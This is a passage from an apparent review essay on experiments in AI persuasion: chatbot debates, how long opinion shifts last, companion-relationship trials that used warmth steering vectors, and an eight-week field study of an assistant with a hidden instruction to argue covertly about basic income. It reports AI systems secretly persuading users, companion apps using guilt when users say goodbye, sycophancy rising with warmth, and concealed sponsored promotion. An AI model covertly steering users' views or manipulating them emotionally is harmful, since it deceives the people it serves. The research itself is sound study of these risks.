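*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In them, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. In each chat, the model argued for an assigned side on one of 707 issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges, but they stayed for seven on average, which took about nine minutes.

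Some participants instead read a 200-word argument written by a model. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points further. GPT-4.5's message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and conversation added 3.6. Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversation was more persuasive than the message by 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5, though the GPT-4o results in their supplement (8.80 points for conversation and 6.05 for the message) give 45 per cent. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one open argument about universal basic income moved people 0.36 SD, 50 per cent more than the average drama.

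A month later, chatting with GPT-4o had almost no estimated advantage over reading its message. The effect of chatting had fallen from 8.80 points to 3.17, and the effect of reading from 6.05 to 3.00. These estimates are imprecise enough that the true difference could be a point or so in either direction, but the advantage of conversation had clearly shrunk.

That does not fit well with the elaboration likelihood model, which implies that people who have to compose replies will think harder and so hold their new view for longer. Seven replies also probably contain more argument than 200 words do, so the early lead may have come from the amount of argument and not from the chance to object.

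### The number of claims

The results for different styles of argument support that reading. Hackenburg and colleagues told models to use one of eight strategies. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Storytelling was less persuasive than facts. Moral reframing (putting the case in terms of the listener's values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences) did worse than the bare instruction to persuade. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

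A second model with web search rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate overall, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. For one version of GPT-4o, the share rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to use facts. Telling a model to make things up did not increase its effect, so falsehood did not seem to be what persuaded people.

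An operator would not need a leading model to get these results. The researchers took a model small enough to run on a laptop, had it draft at least 12 versions of each reply, and used another model to pick the one most likely to change the user's mind. The small model then persuaded people about as well as GPT-4o.

Tailoring added little to persuasion, with an average gain of 0.43 points when models received a participant's initial rating and reasons, or details such as age and party. The experiment measured only the benefit of knowing more about people in advance, since even an untailored chatbot could respond to objections that the user typed. The small gain therefore doesn't necessarily weaken the case for the AI Lena, whose advantage over a radio serial was that she could address Daniel's own fear about seizures.

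Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human persuaders, including champion debaters who had spent about eight paid hours researching the issues and could win up to £1,000. The AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54.

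The researchers then limited the AI to human speed and length. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters with extra coaching, who moved people 9.7 points. A companion that made 37 claims in an evening chat would be tiresome, but one that kept its messages short might still be as persuasive as a coached debater if the user was willing to argue at all.

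### What remains after months

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors asked participants for their opinions again, and 2,782 replied. The table shows their answers alongside the one-month results.

| What people received | Effect straight after (points) | Later effect (points) | Delay | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with GPT-4o, first set | 8.8 | 3.2 | 1 month | 36 per cent |
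| Chat with GPT-4o, second set | 9.0 | 3.8 | 1 month | 42 per cent |
| 200-word message from GPT-4o | 6.1 | 3.0 | 1 month | 50 per cent |
| Chat with a newer model | 12.9 | 1.9 | 5–10 months | 14 per cent |
| Chat with a human persuader | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5–10 months | 5 per cent |

The newer models' remaining effect of 1.9 points is distinguishable from zero (interval 0.4 to 3.3), but the human persuaders' remaining effect of 0.4 points is not. The rows come from different experiments, so they don't show one effect declining over time, but they suggest that effects keep fading after the first month. The AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans'. Hackenburg and colleagues had thought it might, because the AI's long, rapid messages gave people less chance to object.

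A chatbot might have a larger lasting effect if it told stories, which had a small advantage over plain messages in Oschatz and Marker's review. In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Sheen (2025) compared four kinds of argument over 18 weeks. American participants rated the idea of letting people buy and sell kidneys on a nine-point scale. A GPT-3.5 chatbot then argued in favour for about four minutes by telling a story, appealing to emotion, making a utilitarian argument about the benefits to society or making a deontological argument about moral duty. A control group wrote a paragraph about their own view.

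The thesis's results do not clearly support its abstract's claim that only the narrative arguments still worked at seven weeks. By then, 449 of the original 632 participants were left, or about 90 in each group. The narrative group's change since the start was just significant at the usual .05 cut-off (p = .045), and the utilitarian group's narrowly missed it (p = .08). The two effects were almost the same size, 0.22 and 0.19 SD. A test across all the groups found no sign that they had changed by different amounts (p = .77). At 18 weeks, with 350 participants left, the narrative group's change was not significant either.

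The thesis is better evidence that the effects faded. The gap between all the chat groups and the control group was 0.42 SD immediately after the conversation, 0.26 after one week, 0.14 after seven weeks and 0.13 after 18. The last two gaps were not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a lasting effect of that size. In a second study, Sheen found that people who vividly remembered the conversation had changed their views more, while how accurately they remembered the argument made no difference. A character that someone meets every week should be easy to remember, but this may not make it more persuasive, since people may remember a conversation vividly because it changed their mind.

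### Moral judgements after two weeks

In one experiment, the effects did not fade over two weeks. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and had neutral conversations about four others. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating on a nine-point scale fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, which happened with only about half the participants, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. The changes after the first day are not statistically significant, although the abstract describes the effects as growing.

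Regression to the mean could also explain the shifts in ratings. Extreme answers tend to move towards the middle when people answer a second time, whether or not anyone has argued with them. The chatbot argued for leniency when a person's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below, so regression to the mean would produce shifts in the same directions as its arguments. The average rating in the neutral cases stayed steady, but high ratings could have drifted down while low ones drifted up. Teng and colleagues report that a supplementary analysis rules out this explanation. A larger trial with the direction of argument assigned at random would settle the question.

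Two other studies found effects that lasted two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), chatbots that reasoned from either duties or consequences made people more inclined to reason the same way. Only the shift towards duties had partly faded after two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that conversations made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, by 0.41 SD, with no detectable fading after 14 days. General habits of judgement may be more stable than opinions about a policy. Two weeks may also be too soon to see much of the decline.

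### Persuading people to act

Getting people to do something is a different task from changing their minds. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots encourage 14,779 UK adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on topics like nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a neutral chat.

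Support for the petitions rose much less, by 0.15 SD in the second experiment. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures, adding 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a chatbot free to combine every technique. Across versions of the chatbot, success at changing attitudes was unrelated to success at getting signatures. However, there were only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so the researchers could have missed a moderate link.

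Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. It may therefore be easier for a companion to get a user to act on an existing belief than to instil a new one, and a user's actions would not reliably show whether their beliefs had changed.

Hackenburg and colleagues recorded the signatures straight after the chat. The best evidence on whether such effects last comes from the fundraising test in the contest with human persuaders. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. When the same people received another £1 four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

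### Whether friendliness persuades

If people give an AI companion's opinion the weight of a friend's, the companion should be more persuasive than an equally well-informed stranger. Researchers have mostly tested a friendly tone, which is much easier to produce than that kind of relationship.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK to consider flood defences for an imaginary city. Participants read a recommendation by experts to set money aside for the project's risks, then questioned an AI assistant that disputed it. The assistant used the same counter-arguments with everyone, but for some participants it added greetings, praise and emojis, and for some it explained the arguments with analogies from their work or hobbies.

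The neutral, untailored assistant did most to reduce confidence in the experts. Friendliness alone and tailoring alone each weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the one with neither. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, and that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, but they did not test either idea. The separate effects of friendliness and tailoring were also no longer significant after controlling for the length and readability of the answers.

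None of this made a detectable difference to what people decided. In every group, between 54 and 60 per cent of those who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat.

Other findings suggest that a chatbot's warmth can influence people. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people who found a chatbot warm gave more to charity. This is a correlation, and deciding to give may have made people feel more warmly towards the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues also cite work in which warmth made people more willing to accept an AI's answer when they were unsure. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which warmth made people see less risk in using chatbots but did not make people more accepting of them.

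The evidence on human-like personas is also mixed. A meta-analysis cited in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) found that human-like cues had a small but reliable effect on users, which was stronger for rapport and trust than for behaviour.

These results suggest that a friendly style is not very persuasive by itself, but they provide little evidence about friendship. Someone who has confided in a companion for months has reasons to trust it that an unfamiliar assistant can't create by adding an emoji. Research on human persuaders points to the same distinction. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, people who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. But Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a study of voter turnout as evidence that text messages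 can be unusually effective when they come from friends.

### Several conversations on one subject

The researchers paid participants in nearly all these experiments and chose the topic in all of them. The results show that a chatbot can change minds once someone is discussing the right topic with it, but not how often users would bring up that topic or stay on it when they could talk about anything else. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the long, fact-filled conversations that worked best may be the hardest to get people to have outside a survey.

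*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a continuing relationship by having Italian adults talk to the same model four times, a week apart, about the same subject (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation). Each conversation lasted ten turns. Participants' confidence in their initial arguments changed little over the four weeks. They were more likely to report that the conversations had changed their opinion, especially if they trusted AI to begin with.

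This is weak evidence that repetition fails. The models had no side to argue for. They were told to point out fallacies in the user's reasoning, keep replies to about 100 words and never let the user change the subject, which is not how a companion usually behaves. The study had no comparison group without the conversations, and only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final data. The title of the results paper also overstates the findings by limiting persuasion to "psychologically susceptible" people. People who trust AI may just be more willing to credit it with changing their opinion.

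Another four-week study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), found that people judged claims more accurately while an AI was helping them, but when they judged new claims alone later in the same session, their accuracy fell from week to week. The study did not test whether repeated arguments for a single belief have a cumulative effect. Testing this would mean comparing people who had argued with a chatbot once with people who had done so many times. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

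## Trials of relationships with AI over several weeks

If people give more weight to a character's opinions after knowing it for months, their relationship with it must have changed first. In four studies, people talked to a chatbot repeatedly for between five days and four weeks, while researchers tracked how they saw it. One team also recorded participants' views on government policy before and after they discussed it with the chatbot, but has not published those results.

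### How the largest trial varied a chatbot's warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each participant was randomly assigned one of five versions of the same language model. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, expressed emotion, talked about its own life and showed an interest in the user's. Half the participants discussed personal matters and half debated UK policy. Half had a chatbot with notes on their earlier conversations, while the others had one that started each day without any. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions.

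Kirk and colleagues made a chatbot warm by altering its internal calculations. Written instructions would have been simpler, but a user can tell an instructed chatbot to stop being warm. A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes long lists of numbers to the next. The researchers collected about 16,000 pairs of replies, one warm and one cold in each pair. A computer then searched for a single list of numbers, called a steering vector, that made warm replies more likely when added at one of the middle layers and cold replies more likely when subtracted. Adding half of the vector makes the chatbot moderately warm. When simulated users asked for a different manner, the steered model hardly changed, whereas models given written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

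The researchers also scored 100 existing models for warmth. The typical model released in 2025 fell about halfway between the trial's neutral and moderately warm versions.

### Liking it less and missing it more

Psychologists distinguish between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the urge to have more). The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for a milder version of this pattern.

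At first, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to enjoy the cold ones more. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the warm versions. Yet their sadness when each week's conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, and faster with the warm versions.

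The table shows the average gap between the two warm versions and the two cold ones over the trial, on 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold (points) | When measured |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Every session |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | Every session |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Weekly |
| Sadness when the week's chats end | +6.0 | Weekly |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 | Weekly |
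| Comfort sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | Weekly |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | Weekly |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Start and end |
| Thinking that AI seems conscious | +11.0 | End |
| Believing that AI is conscious | +4.9 | End |

The growing sadness is weaker evidence of a deepening bond than it first appears, because most of the rise came in the last week. Participants were then about to lose the chatbot for good, so they were answering the same question about a bigger loss.

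Kirk and colleagues also tested attachment by telling participants that the servers would shut down and offering them an unpaid last chat to say goodbye. Forty-four per cent accepted. Their odds of accepting were about twice those of people who had talked to the chatbot only once, though the two groups were in separate studies. On average, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest version.

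Most participants did not show the split between liking and wanting. About 23 per cent liked the chatbot less over the month but missed it more, while 45 per cent showed a rise in both. These figures count any upward or downward trend, however slight. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would come to like the chatbot less but miss it more.

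Liking and attachment both peaked with the moderately warm version, and the warmest version put some people off. A company that adjusted its companion to keep users coming back would therefore probably not choose the warmest setting.

Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered past chats, but this did not make it more engaging or improve their well-being. It did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points. Warm versions seemed to have memory even when they had none. Still, notes on four weeks of short chats may matter less to a user than a shared history of several years.

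### Believing that AI is conscious

The 4.93-point difference in belief is based on five questions about whether AI is conscious, has feelings, knows that it exists, is hurt by insults and is pleased by thanks. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious. Among people who had one session, the gap between the warm and cold versions was 0.88 points, which could easily be due to chance.

This trial is the clearest sign so far that repeated contact with an AI can change a belief. The belief was about AI in general, not just the chatbot in the trial, and the change did not depend on a debate about consciousness. A chatbot that mentions its feelings every day implies that it has some, much as Gerbner thought television could convey a view of the world without arguing for it.

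It is less clear that the belief built up over the month. People who talked to the chatbot for four weeks answered the questions at the end of their last session, while those who talked to it once answered a month later, when any effect of that conversation might have faded. Kirk and colleagues also did not ask about consciousness at the start, so some of the gap may have come from cold versions making people more sceptical. They did not check whether the difference lasted after the trial.

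AI is also an unusual topic for a chatbot to influence, because users can observe AI for themselves as they chat. Someone who decides after 20 chats that AI has feelings is relying on first-hand experience, however misleading. The AI companion Lena could not give Daniel first-hand experience of a vaccine's safety, only assurances and arguments.

Attachment may not have caused the change in belief about AI consciousness. The belief followed a linear trend from the coldest version to the warmest, whereas attachment peaked at moderate warmth. If attachment were the cause, the moderately warm version should have changed the belief most. The displays of emotion seem a more likely cause.

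### The missing results on policy

The 999 participants assigned to politics chose topics from a list of 25 based on opinion polls, and the chatbot argued in favour of the policy. Participants rated their support for the policy before and after each conversation, but Kirk and colleagues do not report whether that support changed.

They also held back the results of two weekly tasks, in which participants talked with the AI about moral dilemmas and about whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. They said they would report these results in a separate manuscript, which does not seem to have appeared by December 2026. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the institute's research, the speaker presented the findings on persuasion and on relationships as separate lines of work.

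The unpublished ratings cover roughly 19,000 political conversations with chatbots whose warmth the researchers assigned at random. If the warm versions persuaded people more than the cold ones, and their lead grew between the first week and the fourth, that would be direct evidence that a relationship adds to persuasion. If the warm versions never gained a lead, attachment of this strength probably adds little. The ratings would be weaker evidence on whether the effects of repeated arguments for one policy accumulate, since participants could choose a different topic each day.

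### Closeness over five days

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied a shorter period in more detail. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day getting advice on their relationships from a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot had no information about them. For the second, it had summaries of their earlier chats, and for the third, it had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

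All three groups felt closer to the chatbot each day, by about 0.15 points from an average of around 4.2. They also came to see it as more competent and useful, revealed more about themselves and became slightly more willing to take its advice. People with a personalised chatbot did not grow closer to it any faster. But everyone in the study talked to an AI, so Akbulut and colleagues cannot rule out that people simply grew more comfortable with the daily task.

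The growing closeness seems to conflict with the results of the four-week trial, where people felt less and less understood. Timing may explain the difference. Kirk and colleagues first asked about feeling understood at the end of the first week, when a five-day rise like this one would already have ended. People may feel closer to a new chatbot for a few days and then get used to it.

Personalisation initially made people less willing to take advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people found it intrusive for an unfamiliar chatbot to have so much information about them, which would fit Brehm's theory of reactance. But the memory group showed the same reluctance on the first day, when its chatbot had nothing to remember. The instructions to personalise its replies may have made the chatbot sound presumptuous.

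On the last day, participants had to think of unusual uses for a household object, with suggestions from their chatbot, some of which were impossible. Of the four studies, this one came closest to testing whether familiarity makes people accept false claims. People with a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than other participants. Those whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but that result was exploratory. Since all participants had known their chatbot for five days, the task could not show whether they would have accepted fewer suggestions from an unfamiliar one.

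The study also suggests that a chatbot may affect whom else people consult. Participants ended the week more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than a friend or an expert. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with human advisers had fallen in two of the three groups, but not in the group whose chatbot used the questionnaire. If this happened over months, a companion could become more influential because its user heard fewer other opinions.

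### Assigned companions and chosen ones

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the reported effect on their relationships.

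People who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, with a correlation of 0.40. Those who saw it as more humanlike also reported that it had a bigger effect on their relationships with family and friends. They gave both answers in the same surveys, and the people playing word games showed a weaker link of the same kind, so some participants may just have been inclined to give high ratings.

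Four weeks after the trial, 22 per cent of respondents in the Replika group had kept using it, compared with 62 per cent in the word-game group. People evidently find it easy to give up a companion that researchers chose for them, so trials like this one may underestimate how attached people become to companions they seek out. These trials also show that many people would stop using a companion before it could deliver a message planned for the sixth month.

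Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 people who had already chosen a companion on Replika or Character.AI, and 110 of them then talked to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. The chatbot had no name or backstory, only instructions to listen and keep its replies short. People's ratings of their own companion strongly predicted their ratings of the new chatbot. The gap between the two ratings widened in the second week and narrowed from the third.

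In a study by Hwang and colleagues, participants still felt less attached to a new chatbot in the fourth week than to their own companion. On seven-point scales, they rated the intensity of the relationship 0.81 points lower and their parasocial bond 0.64 points lower. These gaps are hard to square with the researchers' conclusion that a few conversations are enough to develop the kind of relationship people have with their own companion. Only 84 people remained by the fourth week, and those who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to leave. The study also had no comparison group of people without a companion. Even so, the carry-over to a new chatbot suggests that an operator could replace a familiar character and keep part of the users' goodwill.

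### From attachment to persuasion

The trials provide some evidence that users who are attached to an AI companion trust it more, but almost none that this trust extends to claims they would otherwise reject. Both would need to be true for attachment to imply that the companion can change users' minds.

Reliance increased with warmth in the four-week trial, but by less than 3 points out of 100. In interviews and chat excerpts in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), users came to treat their companions' judgements as reliable. One man talked to a chatbot called Psychologist about a girl he liked, then went back to it for more guidance. But he wanted advice and may not have had a firm opinion to give up, whereas Daniel already believes that the vaccine is dangerous.

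People also take advice from chatbots they hardly know. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation, and another in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified. Good reasons may therefore explain much of the influence that would otherwise be attributed to a relationship.

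Trust in a chatbot may lead to attachment, rather than attachment leading to trust. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week experiment with ChatGPT in which people who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more dependent on it. A survey finding that attached users are more trusting would not show that attachment caused their trust.

Warmth can reduce trust. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people liked and trusted chatbots less when the chatbots made claims about their relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues found that participants considered warm versions no more helpful than cold ones, so people apparently enjoyed the warmth without thinking it made the chatbot a better source.

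When users confide in a chatbot, they give its operator personal facts to use in an argument. Tailoring arguments to individuals added little to persuasion in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but their models received only brief personal details. Months of conversation could reveal much more, including which objection actually matters to a user.

Warm chatbots also tend to agree with people. When Kirk and colleagues tested a slightly wider range of settings than in the trial, the model's score for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, rose from 37 per cent at the coldest setting to 89 per cent at the warmest. A companion that wins affection by agreeing might lose some of it when it starts to disagree, so an operator trying to persuade users would have to find out how much disagreement they would tolerate.

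The evidence is better that companions can influence what users do about the relationship itself. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said their companions often expressed needs, and that they felt pressure to reassure the companions and to stay. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit which found that five of six companion apps used tactics such as guilt when users said goodbye, and that these tactics increased engagement. The audit tested this on a sample of the general public, so the tactics evidently do not require months of attachment. Staying another ten minutes is also a much smaller concession than changing one's mind about a vaccine.

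A chatbot can also persuade people without being more likeable. In the Hong Kong experiment on moral judgements, Teng and colleagues found that participants rated the chatbot that shifted their views no more likeable than the neutral one.

A trial could directly test whether a relationship with an AI character makes its arguments more persuasive. Everyone would talk to the same character for a month and then be split into three groups. One group would hear an argument from the familiar character. A second would hear the same argument from a new character with the same manner and the same notes about the user, so that only familiarity differed. A third would have an ordinary chat with the familiar character. All three groups would state their views before, straight after and several months later. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* covers a longer period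 of covert argument on policy, but isolating the effect of the relationship would require comparing a familiar speaker with an unfamiliar one.

The trial would need roughly 1,600 people in each of the first two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between them, which is feasible given the size of the trial by Kirk and colleagues. If the familiar character changed more minds than the new one, the relationship itself would have added to the persuasion. If the new character did just as well, operators would gain little from waiting until users were attached before trying to persuade them. The familiar character could also do worse if people resented its attempt to persuade them after a month of undemanding company.

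## An eight-week field experiment on covert chatbot persuasion

Studies that pay people to discuss a set subject with a chatbot do not show how often it would get to make its case in ordinary use. Simon (2026) warned in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that it may be hard to turn AI's persuasive ability into real influence. Tadepalli (2026) saw no evidence in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI was changing minds outside studies. A week later, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla published *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which directly tests whether a chatbot changes people's views in ordinary use. Their chatbot was a general assistant rather than a companion, but people used it for three months, and it had a hidden message to deliver for two of them.

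### An assistant with a hidden instruction

Velez and colleagues built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email to try it. For four weeks they paid participants to use it for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. People who already used another AI could bring over a summary of their preferences. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale over the month. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

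| Group | People | Assistant during the eight weeks | Chat within the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Argued in passing against the user's view of basic income | About autumn |
| Overt | 632 | Ordinary | Devoted to arguing against the user's view of basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | About autumn |

The subject was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, so their views should be fairly easy to change. It also relates to everyday concerns such as work and money, which should give an assistant plenty of chances to mention it.

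The hidden instruction told the model to watch for talk of jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. The model could then add one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation. If no opportunity arose, it was not to mention basic income. When a remark at the end of a reply sounded forced, a second model deleted the paragraph containing it before the user saw the reply.

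This restraint was deliberate, because an operator who wants to persuade people secretly has to avoid being obvious. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok had inserted claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball, and the episode soon became news.

### How often the subject came up

The stealth group had 92,308 conversations with the assistant, about 65 per person. To encourage use, the researchers paid every participant $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the stealth group's conversations.

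Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to see at least one mention, but after five weeks only a third had. In September they added an economics story to the assistant's daily news page and suggested economic or financial topics for conversation on its home page. All three groups got both features, so the hidden instruction was still the only difference between their assistants. By the end, 60 per cent of the stealth group had seen a mention. At the earlier pace, reaching that many people would have taken another 11 weeks.

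Other subjects would have given the assistant even fewer openings. Economic problems came up in 1.8 per cent of conversations, everyday matters of money and work in 4.5 per cent, immigration in 0.3 per cent and abortion in 0.04 per cent.

Some mentions also made a weak case. When arguing against basic income, the chatbot often began by conceding its benefits. Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points.

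### What eight weeks changed

After eight weeks, the stealth group's views had moved 0.034 SD in the intended direction compared with the other two groups (95 per cent interval −0.000 to 0.069). This effect was barely statistically significant on the preregistered one-sided test. In the overt group, a single conversation moved views by 0.36 SD (0.305 to 0.412), about ten times as much.

To illustrate these figures, Velez and colleagues treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a referendum. The overt conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points, and eight weeks of covert remarks by 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

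The comparison somewhat favours the overt chat, because participants gave their opinions immediately after it, whereas those in the stealth group might have last seen a remark about basic income weeks before giving theirs. If the overt effect faded to two-fifths within a month, as happened with some GPT-4o chats, about 0.14 SD would remain, which is still four times the stealth effect.

The researchers also asked about basic income in seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks. The estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, with no clear rise over time. So few people had heard the message in the early weeks that a gradual build-up would have been hard to see, so these results don't rule out that repeated remarks add up.

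### Reach multiplied by effect

The average effect of a covert campaign depends on how many people it reaches and how much it changes those people. Velez and colleagues estimate the complier effect at 0.068 SD. Multiplying this by the 51-percentage-point difference in exposure (0.51 × 0.068) gives about 0.035 SD, which matches the measured average apart from rounding.

Limited reach accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap between the covert and overt approaches, and the weakness of the remarks themselves for a factor of about five. If the assistant's arguments had reached everyone with the same force, the average effect would have doubled to 0.068 SD, which is still only about a fifth of 0.36.

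The models could persuade more strongly than they did in the field experiment. In a separate test with 1,000 people, a single conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 SD with one of the two models behind the assistant and by 0.82 SD with the other. In the field experiment, however, the assistant's sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, or about two sentences, which left little room for evidence. The median in the overt chat was 212 words.

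Evidence seems to matter most, at least for conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had chatbots argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed, removing one feature of the conversation at a time. Halving the length of the replies or replacing the dialogue with one message tailored to the person's reasons made little difference. The effect fell substantially only when they told the chatbot to persuade without facts or arguments. An operator may therefore need only one occasion to make a proper case, which a passing remark doesn't provide.

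The effect of the covert remarks may also have faded quickly. About a quarter of those who completed the final survey had been in a conversation with an opening to mention basic income within the previous 24 hours. Among them, the average effect was 0.099 SD, and the complier effect was 0.14 SD. When the researchers included anyone with an opening in the past week, the average effect fell to 0.059 SD. This analysis is only suggestive, because the researchers ran it after seeing the main result and because people who had recently discussed money may differ from those who had not. If the effect does fade this quickly, a character would have to keep returning to its subject to maintain even a small effect.

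Hearing more persuasive remarks did not appear to change people's views more. Velez and colleagues used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings that person would give the assistant. The third with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect on their views was no larger. The gap was only about one conversation in eight weeks. If every conversation had added equally to the effect, the groups would have differed by only about 0.03 SD, which the experiment could easily have missed.

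The covert remarks moved opponents of basic income 0.057 SD towards it, but moved supporters only 0.022 SD away. In the overt chat, supporters moved more than opponents, by 0.42 SD compared with 0.22 SD. Supporters were evidently open to persuasion, so the weak covert effect on them is more likely due to the hedged and less frequent remarks they received than to stubbornness.

### Covert persuasion on a subject already under discussion

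Secrecy alone does not explain the small effect. In the third week, before the main experiment began, Velez and colleagues asked participants to discuss social media with the assistant. Half used a version secretly instructed to argue that social media is good for mental health, and half used a version that gave both sides. The hidden argument moved opinions by 0.168 SD, five times the effect of the later campaign about basic income.

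This time the assistant could argue without waiting for an opening and continue for as long as the conversation stayed on the subject. Three weeks after the first survey, the effect was 0.101 SD, or about 60 per cent of its original size. It then stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several weeks. By nine weeks it had fallen to 0.03 SD and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The instruction mostly made people less inclined to think social media harmful, and did little to convince them of benefits such as keeping in touch with friends. The most persistent change was that people who had heard the one-sided case were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. The difference was still about 0.1 SD in most of the surveys over the next eight weeks. The researchers had not registered this test in advance, and with five statements tested, one may look unusually persistent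 by chance.

A shopping experiment also measured the effect of covert persuasion when the user had already raised the subject. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose an e-book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When a chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8 per cent of people chose one. The share was 61.2 per cent when the chatbot actively promoted them, and 40.7 per cent when it also had to hide that it was doing so.

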